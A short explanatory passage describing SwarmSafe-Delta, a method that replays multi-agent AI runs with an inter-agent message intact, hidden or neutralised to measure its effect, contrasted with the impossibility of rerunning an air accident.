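Researchers can run many more comparisons when an experiment needs no retraining. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) freezes a team of AI agents just before one receives a message from another, then replays what follows with the message intact, hidden or replaced by neutral text of the same length. It does this from 959 starting points, keeping everything before the message identical across the three versions. Accident investigators can't rerun Flight 514 from 7,000 feet with the controller's clearance worded differently.
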